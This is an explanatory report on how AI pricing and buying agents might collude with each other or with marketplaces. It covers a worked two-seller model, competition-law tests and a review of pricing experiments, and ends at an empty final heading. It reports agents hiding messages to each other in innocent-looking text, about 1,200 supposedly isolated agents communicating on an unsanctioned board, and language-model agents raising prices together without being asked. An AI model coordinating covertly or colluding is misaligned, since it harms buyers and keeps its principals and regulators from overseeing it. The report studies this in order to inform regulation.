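# Collusion between AI agents and market intermediaries, and the case for neutral market infrastructure

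## AI agents, intermediaries and a small worked market

An AI agent in a market is software, built on an AI model, that sets prices, bids, negotiates or buys on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Agents and their principals mostly meet other buyers and sellers through an intermediary, which is any party that stands between buyers and sellers and can affect who meets whom or on what terms.

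Collusion is coordination among parties who would otherwise compete, at the expense of the people they trade with. Sellers can collude to keep prices up, and bidders in an auction can collude to keep them down. Competition law developed to deal with human colluders, who met, wrote to each other and sometimes kept notes. AI agents that set prices for rival firms might reach the same result without anyone noticing, either alone or with an intermediary's help. An intermediary can also exploit buyers without any collusion among sellers, by steering the buyers' agents to whichever offer pays it the most. Neutral market infrastructure is proposed as a response to both problems. The market's operator would treat participants by published rules that do not depend on who they are or what they pay, and would gain nothing from who wins a trade. The value of this proposal depends on how easily agents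 could sustain collusion and whether the intermediary would gain or lose from it.

### Who meets whom

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market for AI agents with a defined role for each party. The principals are customers and businesses. Each customer has a buyer's agent, called an "Assistant Agent" in the paper, that asks what the customer wants, searches for suppliers, bargains and pays. The businesses have sellers' agents, called "Service Agents", that keep the catalogue, manage prices and process orders. A central server runs the search, carries messages between the agents and handles the money. Agents can take five actions, all of which go through the server: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay and fetch new messages.

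Because of this routing, only the operator can read all the messages the agents exchange. Through these messages, the buyer's agent learns which businesses can fill the order and at what price, and the seller's agent learns the customer's budget and tastes. Neither agent has this information at the start.

People are building this arrangement because two agents can go through a business's options with almost no effort from the customer or the business. Bansal and colleagues point out that a business may not list every version of its product on its website, so a customer who wants an unusual one has to phone around.

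In real markets, several kinds of business do parts of that server's job. A marketplace lists many sellers' offers, ranks them and usually takes a cut of each sale. An auctioneer collects bids and uses a rule to pick the winner and the price, so it knows the losing bids as well as the winning one. A shared pricing service recommends or sets prices for sellers that may well compete with each other, often using data they supply. A shopping assistant is harder to classify because it is both a buyer's agent and an intermediary. When ChatGPT recommends a washing machine, it acts for the person who asked, but OpenAI shapes how it picks its sources and how many offers it shows.

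Another party, the model provider, is easy to overlook because it need not deal with the buyers or the sellers. *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on the AI agent business by the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, sets out three ways for a developer to get a model for an agent. It can train its own, rent access to somebody else's through a programming interface, or download one whose maker has released the weights (the numbers that training produces). Only the first gives it a model that its rivals cannot also get, and it is by far the most demanding. So two shops that have never communicated may hand their pricing to copies of the same model, with the same tendencies. Experiments on agents' pricing have begun to test whether this leads the shops to charge the same prices.

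### How far agent-run trade has come

French evidence suggests that buying through AI agents has not gone very far yet. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, drew on hearings and about forty responses to a public consultation. Citing the research firm Sensor Tower, it reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the AI agent sector worldwide in May 2026. The authority uses "AI agent" to cover ordinary chat assistants as well as software that carries out tasks, so the figure does not show who handles purchases, let alone who supplies shops with pricing software. It does suggest that a few companies will provide most of the buyers' agents if consumers start to buy through the assistants they already use.

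Agents currently send French online shops under 5% of their traffic. Some respondents to the consultation expect a share close to 25% by 2030, and the Autorité de la concurrence's accompanying press release, *AI agents*, gives 20 to 25%. These forecasts are guesses by people in the trade, who disagreed about how soon agents would be buying anything. In the first half of 2024, direct visits made up a little over 48% of traffic to French shopping sites and unpaid search results about 39%. An agent share of 25% would therefore be large, but smaller than the share from search was then.

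In July 2026 no company offered French consumers an agent that could complete a purchase. Agents recommended a product and linked to the shop, where the person confirmed the order and paid, a stage that some in the industry call "conversational commerce". One obstacle is technical, because shop pages were designed for human readers. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably, though the estimate comes from Mirakl, which sells a remedy and may overstate the problem. Another obstacle is reluctance. In a survey by Fevad, the French e-commerce federation, 57% gave the wish to keep full control as a reason to hold back.

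Companies are nonetheless building the infrastructure for agents to trade. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format agents can use to read catalogues, place orders and pay. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa and others. The two differ in how merchants join, which affects who controls access. A merchant has to apply to join OpenAI's programme and then submit its catalogue in regular feeds, whereas under Google's protocol it posts a file on its own site listing what the site can do.

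Trade with AI agents on both sides exists mainly in trials. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a classified-ads marketplace for one week among employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. More than 500 items were on offer, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Agents can therefore close small sales between colleagues, but this result has little bearing on how the agents of rival firms would behave when they meet every day in the market for the same product.

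The Autorité de la concurrence considers AI agents' field of action too narrow at this stage for algorithmic price-fixing, because they do not yet negotiate or truly stand in for the buyer. For now it mainly recommends applying existing law in full. Respondents thought the risk would become real if agents came to set prices for shops and bargain for buyers, and greater if only a few different agents were in use. This view of the current risk applies only to the new consumer-facing agents, not to the older pricing algorithms that shops use. In a joint 2019 study, the French and German authorities had already examined the danger of several merchants using identical pricing algorithms.

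### Two sellers and a high price

A small example lets us calculate the incentives. Two sellers offer the same product on one marketplace. Each unit costs its seller 9, and the marketplace keeps 10% of the price. Buyers choose the cheaper offer and split evenly between the sellers if the prices match.

At a price of 10 the marketplace keeps 1, the seller's remaining 9 just covers the cost, and profit is nil. Buyers take 100 units a day. Ten is the competitive price, the one that results when each seller sets its price independently of its rivals. At anything higher, either seller could go slightly lower and take all the custom. At anything lower, every sale loses money. (Nil profit is less bleak than it sounds, since economists count an ordinary return on the owner's capital as part of the cost.)

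If both sellers charge 16, the marketplace keeps 1.60 of each sale, leaving the seller 14.40, or 5.40 after the cost of 9. Demand falls to 80 units a day, so the two sellers earn 432 a day between them, or 216 each. A price held above the competitive price in this way is called supracompetitive.

The arrangement gives each seller a reason to undercut the other. A seller who charges 15.99 takes all 80 sales and earns about 432 that day instead of 216. The rival, having sold nothing, returns to 10 the next morning, and both earn nothing from then on. This threat is believable because once each seller expects the other to charge 10, neither can earn more by charging a different price.

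Whether the cut is worth it depends on how much the seller cares about the days after. The discount factor, d, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to profit one period later compared with profit now. The period here is a day. With d = 0.9, a profit of 100 tomorrow counts as 90 today, and the same profit the day after as 81. Staying at 16 for good is then worth

216 + 216d + 216d² + … = 216 / (1 − d),

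and cutting is worth 432 once. The high price lasts if

216 / (1 − d) ≥ 432, which means d ≥ 1/2.

With n sellers, each earns only 432/n a day at the high price, while a seller who undercuts still takes about 432. The condition therefore becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n, which means d must be at least two-thirds with three sellers and 0.9 with ten.

Suppose next that the undercutting stays unseen for k days. The cheat collects 432 on each of them, worth 432(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) in all, and with two sellers the high price survives only if d^k ≥ 1/2. For k = 10 that requires d of at least 0.933. The general rule is d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, which gives these minimum values of d:

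| Sellers | Rivals respond after 1 day | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.933 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.996 |

A cartel (a group of colluding sellers) therefore benefits when its members detect each other's price cuts quickly. A seller tempted to cut its price weighs what it can earn before its rival notices against what it loses afterwards. If the rival will match the new price within minutes, the seller gains almost nothing by cutting. Take two sellers who value tomorrow's profit at only 0.4 of today's. If the response takes a day, they cannot hold the price at 16. If it takes an hour, the relevant weight is the one on profit an hour away, 0.4^(1/24) or about 0.96, and they can hold it easily. Public prices let buyers compare offers, but they also help sustain the high price when sellers' software checks them every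 few minutes.

The thresholds should not be taken too literally. It makes sense for d to reflect both interest and the chance that tomorrow's profit never comes, because a new seller enters or the product goes out of date. If d reflected interest alone, it would be so close to 1 that almost any cartel would hold. At 10% a year, an undercutter would have to stay hidden for about seven years before cheating became profitable. With a 5% chance each day that the profits end, d is about 0.95, and the two sellers' arrangement can withstand 13 days of unseen undercutting but not 14.

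The ten-day delay in the example is also unrealistic, because a seller who loses every sale overnight would not need that long to work out why. Long delays fit markets where sales vary so much that one bad day proves nothing, or where sellers give discounts in private. Agents that bargain by message, as in the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, could give private discounts all the time, which would make a cartel harder to police unless someone who reads all the messages polices it.

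Real buyers are also less alert than the ones in this example. Some respondents told the Autorité de la concurrence that agents which reorder automatically may keep buying the same product without looking at alternatives. If only half of the rival's customers moved to the cheaper offer, undercutting would earn 324 instead of 432, and the threshold for d would fall from a half to a third. This assumes the rival still responds by cutting its price to 10, which a seller with loyal customers might not do. Agents that compare every offer on every purchase would have the opposite effect, because they would make a price cut more profitable.

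The condition determines when a high price can last, but not how it starts. When d is at least 1/2, the two sellers could equally well settle at 12 or 14, or stay at 10.

### What the marketplace earns

So far the marketplace has only collected its 10% commission. When the price rises from 10 to 16, the daily value of sales rises from 1,000 to 1,280 and the commission rises from 100 to 128, so the marketplace gains 28 a day from an arrangement it has taken no part in. If it had charged a flat fee of 1 per unit instead, the competitive price would still be 10, but the move to 16 would cut its daily revenue from 100 to 80.

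| Per day | Price 10 | Price 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 80 |
| Buyers pay | 1,000 | 1,280 |
| Cost of the goods | 900 | 720 |
| Marketplace's revenue, 10% commission | 100 | 128 |
| Both sellers' profit, 10% commission | 0 | 432 |
| Marketplace's revenue, flat fee of 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Both sellers' profit, flat fee of 1 | 0 | 480 |

The money comes from the buyers, who pay 480 more than before for the 80 units that still sell. Under the commission, 432 of this goes to the sellers and 48 to the marketplace, which loses 20 in commission on the 20 units that no longer sell. The people who would have bought those units go without something they were willing to pay at least 10 for.

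Whether the marketplace gains depends on how buyers respond. The price has risen by 60%, so the commission grows only if more than 62.5 units still sell. If demand fell to 60 units, the marketplace would take 96 a day and be worse off, while the sellers would still make 324 between them. The marketplace's interests can therefore differ from the sellers' even under a percentage commission. The daily figures also leave out buyers who get tired of high prices and move to another marketplace, which could matter a lot where a good alternative is easy to reach. The commission gives the marketplace a motive to welcome the high price, though a weak one in some markets, but this is not evidence that any marketplace has acted on it.

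A flat fee would not stop the sellers from colluding either. Each would earn 240 a day at a price of 16, and a seller who undercut would take about 480, so the high price would still last whenever d is at least 1/2. But the fee does affect whether the marketplace, which sees every offer and every sale, loses money when they keep the price high.

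## What counts as collusion when the traders are programs

The two sellers in the worked market could reach a price of 16 in several ways. They could agree on it by email, or one could raise its price to 16 and wait to see whether the other followed. Their customers would pay the same extra 480 a day in every case. Economists and lawyers draw the line between collusion and ordinary business in different places, and both drew it with human sellers in mind.

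### Agreement, expectation and coincidence

Explicit collusion is coordination based on an agreement that the parties reach by communicating. The sellers discuss the price, settle on 16 and rely on each other's word.

In tacit collusion, the parties coordinate through their expectations of how the others will react, without any agreement. For example, one seller raises its price from 10 to 16 hoping that its rival will follow, and the rival does so because it can see that refusing would bring the price back to 10. Lawyers often call this conscious parallelism.

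Mere parallel conduct involves no coordination. If the product's cost rises from 9 to 10.80, the competitive price rises from 10 to 12, and both sellers will raise their prices on the same morning without either taking the other into account.

Collusion and independent reactions to the same change in costs can be very hard to tell apart from outside. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives the example of petrol stations. When the price of crude oil rises, they all pay more at wholesale and raise their prices by about the same amount at about the same time. A successful cartel's price rise would look much the same on a chart.

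### Two tests

The economist Harrington defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. By this definition, the two sellers would earn their 432 a day without colluding if a government imposed a minimum price of 16. Harrington compares collusion to a self-enforcing contract. Because no court will make a seller honour a cartel, the punishment has to cost the cheat more than it gained, and carrying it out has to be in the other sellers' interest.

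In the example market, the punishment was a permanent return to 10. A one-day return would be too mild to deter cheating, because the cheat would gain 216 today and lose 216 tomorrow, and tomorrow's loss counts for less. A two-day return is enough if d is at least about 0.62, because the loss of 216d + 216d² then outweighs the gain of 216.

A program can contain such a scheme in a single line: charge 16 if both sellers charged 16 yesterday, otherwise charge 10. Two programs that charge 16 whatever their rival does would also keep the price at 16, but they would not be colluding on Harrington's definition, because neither would punish the other for undercutting. Each would just be missing an opportunity to undercut the other. Learning programs can end up at high prices for either reason, and the price alone is not enough to determine which.

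In law, whether collusion is illegal depends on how the firms came to coordinate. American courts applying the Sherman Act look for an agreement, which they have described as a "meeting of minds". European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate through some form of contact without concluding a deal. Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, a law firm's summary of EU guidance, explains that a firm may be taking part in a concerted practice if it merely accepts sensitive commercial information from a competitor. In both the US and the EU, tacit collusion without contact is generally lawful.

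The two tests can therefore give different results. If two managers agree on 16 and both cheat the next morning, they have broken the law even though their scheme never worked. They have probably broken no law if they reach 16 only by watching each other's prices, although that scheme does work.

This result is odd, since the working scheme is the one that costs customers money. Harrington quotes the American judge Stephen Breyer, who thought such pricing undesirable but saw no workable remedy, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how competitors will react when it sets prices. A manager's strategy is also hard to prove, because it is in the manager's head and sales data rarely reveal it.

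Harrington argues that the second difficulty is smaller when the traders are programs. An investigator can read the code or, if the program has learned a rule too complicated to read, feed it invented price histories and record how it responds. An investigator could therefore run the economists' test in practice. The law has so far made little use of that test, and applying it would still require judgement, because competitive sellers also respond to each other's prices.

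### Who decided what

*Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, by the competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, describes four scenarios in which software can be involved in collusion, sorted by what the people behind it had agreed or intended. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still uses these scenarios and goes through them in *AI and collusion* (2026).

| Scenario | What the people do | Evidence of agreement | Legal position |
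|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Rivals agree on prices and have software carry out the plan | Strong | Illegal in itself |
| Hub and spoke | Many rivals take their prices from one algorithm | Mixed | Illegal in itself, or judged by purpose and effects |
| Predictable agent | Each firm separately programs its software to follow price rises and punish cuts | None | Possibly unlawful, if the firm wanted or foresaw the result |
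| Autonomous machine | Each firm gives its software a goal, such as profit, and the software learns how to reach it | None | Unclear |

The messenger scenario has already occurred among poster sellers on Amazon Marketplace, who agreed to coordinate their prices and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Authorities in both the United States and Britain brought cases. The software made the cartel easier to run but raised no new legal question, because the people had made the agreement themselves.

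A hub-and-spoke arrangement combines horizontal coordination, which is among competitors such as two sellers of the same product, with vertical coordination, which is between parties at different levels of a market, such as a seller and a marketplace. The competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common third party (the hub). Ezrachi and Stucke use Uber as an example. Each driver's arrangement with Uber is vertical and looks harmless by itself. But drivers who all take their fares from Uber's algorithm no longer compete with each other on fares, which is a horizontal effect. Whether this amounts to a conspiracy depends on the algorithm's purpose and what the participants knew.

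A predictable agent and an autonomous machine differ in what the firm foresaw. Harrington's example is a pure case of the autonomous machine. Two managers each buy a learning program without knowing the other has done so, and neither understands how it works. Some months later, both are pleased to see that their profits have risen.

This boundary seems less firm now than when Ezrachi and Stucke drew it. A firm that has read about experiments in which learning agents raised prices, and then lets such an agent set its own prices, can hardly claim that it never considered that outcome. The boundary is even less clear for agents that take instructions in ordinary language. Someone who tells an agent to "maximise long-run profit and avoid price wars" has not told it to punish a rival's price cut, but has done more than set a profit goal.

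### Hidden from whom

People often call collusion between AI agents covert, but the term doesn't specify who it is hidden from. It could be hidden from the agents' own principals, the customers, the intermediary or the authorities, and collusion hidden from one of them may still be visible to another.

Nobody has concealed anything from Harrington's two managers. They can see the prices and profits, but they do not understand the rule that produces them. The case is different if agents actively hide things from the people they act for. As the CMA notes, laboratory research has shown that AI agents can hide messages to each other inside innocent-looking text. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation group METR, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated but exchanged messages on a board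 nobody had sanctioned. This happened during a test of hacking skills, not in a market.

Collusion is easiest to hide from customers. They see a price of 16 but can't tell from the page that independent sellers would have charged 10. An agent that compares every offer can't tell either if all the offers are at 16.

The intermediary usually sees more. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, every message passes through the operator's server, so agents could hide their dealings from the operator only by talking elsewhere or in code. But the operator might not object to collusion. The marketplace in the worked example collects more commission at a price of 16 than at 10, even though fewer units sell, so it has a small financial incentive not to report collusion to authorities that rely on it to do so.

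Authorities can demand records that customers never see, and they can reward insiders for information. The CMA pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. Rewards work because the members of a human cartel know that it exists. If two programs settled on a price of 16 by trial and error, no employee at either firm has anything to report. Investigators are left with the price history and the programs themselves, and a firm that replaces its software every few months may not have kept the relevant version.

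None of this requires a secret message. Suppose one seller's agent raises its price from 10 to 16 at three in the morning and holds it there for a minute. If the rival's agent follows, both stay at 16; otherwise the first agent returns to 10. In the worked market the attempt costs nothing, because the seller was making no profit at 10. In a real market the seller would lose a few night-time sales. Every step is public, but an onlooker could not tell whether the move was an invitation, an experiment or a mistake.

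Ezrachi and Stucke recount a similar case from the early 1990s, in which the US Justice Department alleged that airlines had bargained over fares through their shared system for publishing them. An airline could propose a higher fare by filing it with a first ticket date in the future, at little risk because it could still withdraw the fare. Its rivals responded with their own filings. The exchange might go on for weeks, sometimes linking one route to another, until they had all filed the same fare with the same starting date. Travel agents also used the system but could not see some of the codes that carried the proposals.

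Pricing software would need only seconds to exchange the signals that airlines took weeks to exchange through filings. Ezrachi and Stucke point out that firms used to announce a price rise perhaps thirty days ahead and wait for rivals to respond, whereas programs can go through several rounds before many customers have noticed. A firm therefore risks less by signaling, and people have less time to notice the signal.

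### Five cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular cases. The table's middle column applies Harrington's definition, and the last column applies the legal test.

| Case | Does reward and punishment hold the price up? | Is there an agreement or concerted practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learn separately and end up matching prices | Depends on the rule each has learned | No |
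| Two rivals use the same model with the same instructions | Not for that reason alone | No, unless they adopted it in concert |
| Two agents agree on a price in a chat their owners never read | Yes, if they will punish a breach | Probably, but unsettled |
| Rivals buy advice from one pricing service | Depends on what follows when a client undercuts | Yes, if they coordinate or exchange confidential data through it |
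| A marketplace and a seller each profit from a buyer's agent's error, without contact | No | No |

To test agents that learned separately, an investigator could tell one that its rival had cut its price from 16 to 15.99 and observe its response. An agent maximizing only immediate profit would cut its price to 15.98 and take the sales. A drop to 10, followed later by a return to 16, makes little sense except as punishment. If the agent stayed at 16, something other than the threat of retaliation would have to explain the price, perhaps that the agent had stopped experimenting too soon. Results would seldom be this clear with real products and demand.

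Harrington thinks the firms in this case have broken no American law. Their managers chose the software independently and did not foresee the outcome, and the programs exchanged nothing except prices. He also doubts that programs can have a meeting of minds, citing the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can handle symbols correctly without understanding them. A court probably wouldn't reach that question, because the lack of communication would settle the case. Some lawyers he quotes object that programmers could have built compliance into the software. Harrington replies that courts take compliance to mean not communicating, and these programs did not communicate.

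Using the same model does not by itself show that two traders are colluding. Two copies with the same instructions may both charge the competitive price of 10. The US Justice Department wrote in 2017, in a note that Harrington cites, that competitors who unknowingly buy the same pricing software have not reached an agreement, even if the software aligns their prices. They would have an agreement if each had signed up on the understanding that the other would too.

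Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that similar programs may find it easier to anticipate each other. In the extreme case, each agent would assume that its copy will choose whatever it chooses. It would then expect to gain nothing by undercutting, because both would charge 15.99 and split the sales as before at a slightly lower price. Such agents would charge 16 even if they met only once and could not punish each other later. Neither Harrington's definition nor a legal test that requires an agreement would cover them, although buyers would be no better off than under a cartel. Experiments are needed to find out whether any current model reasons this way when it sets prices.

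The unread chat is closer to traditional price-fixing. To an economist, the messages alone prove little. Two agents that promise each other a price of 16 and will never trade again have good reason to break the promise. But if they meet daily and each will respond to the other's price cut with its own, the promise describes a working scheme. Legally, the chat is the kind of evidence that is missing when agents learn separately. Harrington's view that firms are not breaking the law assumes that their programs see only ordinary market data, and he accepts that coordinating through other messages would not be allowed.

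The law is unsettled on whether an agreement between agents counts as an agreement between their firms. American courts have held companies responsible for employees who fixed prices against express instructions. Extending this to agents would be natural, particularly when the firm gave the agent the power to set prices and bargain, but Harrington doubts that courts would accept that programs can agree to anything. A firm would be unwise to rely on that doubt. The CMA warns firms that they can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover for breaking competition law, and tells them to understand the technology they use.

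When rivals share a pricing service, the legal test for collusion can be easier to meet than Harrington's definition. According to the CMA, rivals that pass confidential information through a pricing provider may be breaking the law even if they have never been in contact. A firm may be at risk if it could reasonably expect the advice to draw on a competitor's private data, even if nobody told it so. Harrington's definition would require that a client who ignored the advice and undercut the others would suffer later because they cut their prices too, either on the service's advice or on their own.

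Harrington has since looked for signs of an agreement in prices. According to Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, a summary of that research, if firms have agreed to adopt a third party's algorithm, its prices should be higher when more firms have adopted it, and adopters should on average charge more than non-adopters. A court would still want other evidence.

The last case involves no competitors. Suppose a buyer's agent tends to pick whatever is at the top of the list. The marketplace finds that it earns more commission when it puts more expensive products there, and a seller finds that certain phrases in a product description win more sales. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) calls this pattern tacit collusion, but also says that the two sides neither communicate nor respond to each other's conduct, and that they need no punishments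 because neither is tempted to stop. On those facts it is not collusion by either test, nor is it tacit collusion as defined here, since neither party's behaviour depends on how it expects the other to react. If the marketplace stopped putting more expensive products first, the seller would have no reason to retaliate and would still gain from using the same phrases. The buyer can still lose a good deal of money, but the remedy has to come from a better buyer's agent or from limits on how the marketplace ranks its offers, because the marketplace and the seller have no arrangement to break up.

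## Whether competing AI agents raise prices together

In simulated markets with two or three sellers, AI agents often set prices above the competitive level even though nobody has asked them to cooperate. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much would carry over to real shops. The reason matters because, without a threat of retaliation, high prices can collapse as soon as one firm tries undercutting the others.

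### Programs that learn by trial and error

Much of the concern goes back to an experiment that the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published in 2020. They had two programs set prices in the same market over and over. Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of scores. The table has a row for every pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the last period, and a column for every price the program could charge now. Each score estimates the profit that this price will bring, now and later. After every period the program adjusts the score of the price it has just charged:

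new score = (1 − r) × old score + r × (profit this period + d × best score in the new row)

Here d is the discount factor and r sets how fast the program learns. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with r at 0.15, so each new result makes up 15% of the new score. The program usually charges the price with the highest score in its row, but it sometimes tries one at random, less often over time.

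The last term lets a program learn about retaliation. A price cut may bring in money today and still get a poor score if it leads to a row in which the rival also charges a low price.

The two products in this market are similar but not identical, so a seller who undercuts gains many, but not all, of the rival's customers. Each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Most later experiments use the same market.

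The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. To test whether anything kept prices there, the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its price too, then gradually raised it again. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the test with programs of this kind in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. The programs' behavior met Harrington's definition of collusion, because the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the first program had, and the first program earned less than if it had kept its price high.

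Some economists attribute these results to quirks in how the programs explore, and other learning methods behave differently. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven learning algorithms other than Q-learning in every combination, in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended close to the competitive price. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods to get there, which is more than a year at one price change a minute.

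### Language models and their instructions

A language model does not need such a learning period, because it has already picked up a good deal about trade from its training text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two pricing agents built on language models in the market from the 2020 experiment. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales, but not the demand curve. Each was instructed in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the rival was also software.

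The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In the paper's August 2026 version, the result also holds when demand fluctuates, when the two firms use different agents, and with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model.

A few lines of the instructions affected how high prices went. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and another said that a lower price could sell more units. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but under the first the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

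Agents with the first text also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, Fish and colleagues rewound a session, replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage from another session that warned against price wars, and let the session continue. The agent then charged substantially more. Reasoning about the danger of price wars therefore helps keep prices up, although the test can't show where in its training the model acquired that reasoning.

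The data an agent receives seems to matter at least as much as its instructions. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a model. In the first, the agent sets a price every period after reading the full record, including the rival's prices. In the second, it reads only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, gives a set of probabilities from which software draws the prices. Both versions played against copies of themselves in the market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Customers kept 15% of the total gain from trade (the gap between what they would pay and what the goods cost) with the first version and 95% with the second.

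Bichler and colleagues then turned to the market with two slightly different products and changed one feature at a time. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price.

Hiding prices does not necessarily restore competition. When an agent with the full record met one that could not see its rival's prices, the second agent inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable and raised its own prices after the first did. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with 0.356 when both agents could see prices. The ceiling was 0.36, and competitive prices were below about 0.13. Each average comes from a single run, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

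Sellers may also adopt these agents for reasons unrelated to collusion. Against four ordinary learning algorithms, the agent that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72% of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were slower to adapt.

### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

Fish and colleagues found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less, and that the effect faded over several periods. They took this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment. But in this market, a seller that cares only about today's profit would also respond to a rival's price cut, lowering its own price by roughly 30 to 45% as much. Tran and Yu applied a similar statistical test to an agent instructed to consider only the current period, and that agent also appeared to punish its rival.

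For a more direct test, they copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the rival's next prices with those in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that then charges 1.63 has fully matched the cut.

Of nine language models working from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut in this sense, by matching it almost exactly. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report a stronger result for the same model. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, so longer runs might have produced different results.

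The other models often wrote about price wars or retaliation without ever retaliating. Some high prices didn't look strategic. Multiplying every amount in the market by ten should make no difference to a seller who is thinking about its rival, but in six of seven tests across six models, it changed how high the agents priced relative to the competitive level.

Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcing choices that had brought more profit, and the outcome depended on the training partner. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup near the competitive level and ignored the rival. They learned to keep the price high when the partner copied their last price. When two models trained this second way competed, they charged about twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Neither reacted when the other cut its price, however, so either could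 have earned more by undercutting the other.

The models learned to match price cuts when they trained against a partner that kept undercutting them. Two copies of such a model again charged about twice their cost and earned almost the same profit as the pair that never reacted. In four of nine training runs, however, a seller that cut its price by 10% now lost money. An investigator with only the prices and profits could not tell the two pairs apart, but a firm could do so by cutting its price for a day.

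Even the matching pair did not deter undercutting very well, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A price war would have deterred the undercutting partner, but no model discovered this by itself. In each of the nine runs, the models tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn from it. The trained models had at most four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger model with longer training might well learn to use price wars. For now, Tran and Yu's results suggest that many of the high prices in these experiments would not last if a rival tried undercutting and learned that it was profitable.

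### Rivals that differ

Real competitors don't usually run the same agent with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested the effect of such differences using an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two agents instructed to value future profit (a discount factor of 0.95) settled at a price of 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price, in all ten runs. The excess fell to 10% when one agent cared only about the current period, and to 7% when one could not see the other's past prices. Theory predicts both results. In the worked market with two sellers, for example, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain high prices rises from a half to two-thirds if a rival notices a price cut only half the time.

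Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program reduced the excess to 2–8%, and their prices never settled. The language model kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, while the Q-learning program kept changing its price and undercutting the language model. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of the same model left the excess at 21%. The larger one held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one began to follow it.

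Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up the coordination, and that the excess falls to 3% with five sellers. This seems overstated, because they measure every market against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns below correct for this by recalculating the competitive price from the paper's demand curve.

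| Sellers | Average price | Excess over 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Excess over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did. They took longer to settle, averaging 542 periods instead of 195, and five sellers never settled within 1,000 periods. Coordination was harder with more sellers in this experiment, but customers still overpaid when there were five.

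The price of 2.00 with three sellers is also what a monopolist owning all three products would charge. The match may be a coincidence, because 2.00 is a round number and twice the cost, and Tran and Yu's small models set it too.

With GPT-5-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, differences between agents mattered less. The excess was 57% for two patient agents, 36% when one was impatient, and 42% when one did not have its rival's prices. All three prices were above what a monopolist would charge, so the agents overcharged customers and also earned less profit than they could have.

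Using models from different suppliers may not help either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies a market with four sellers, each using a cheap model from a different company (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek), and finds that variety in itself does not reduce collusion. A single participant could determine how high prices went or how stable they were. This is compatible with what Keppo and colleagues found, since they varied patience, data and type of algorithm, whereas models from different companies may still approach pricing in much the same way.

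### Agents that can talk

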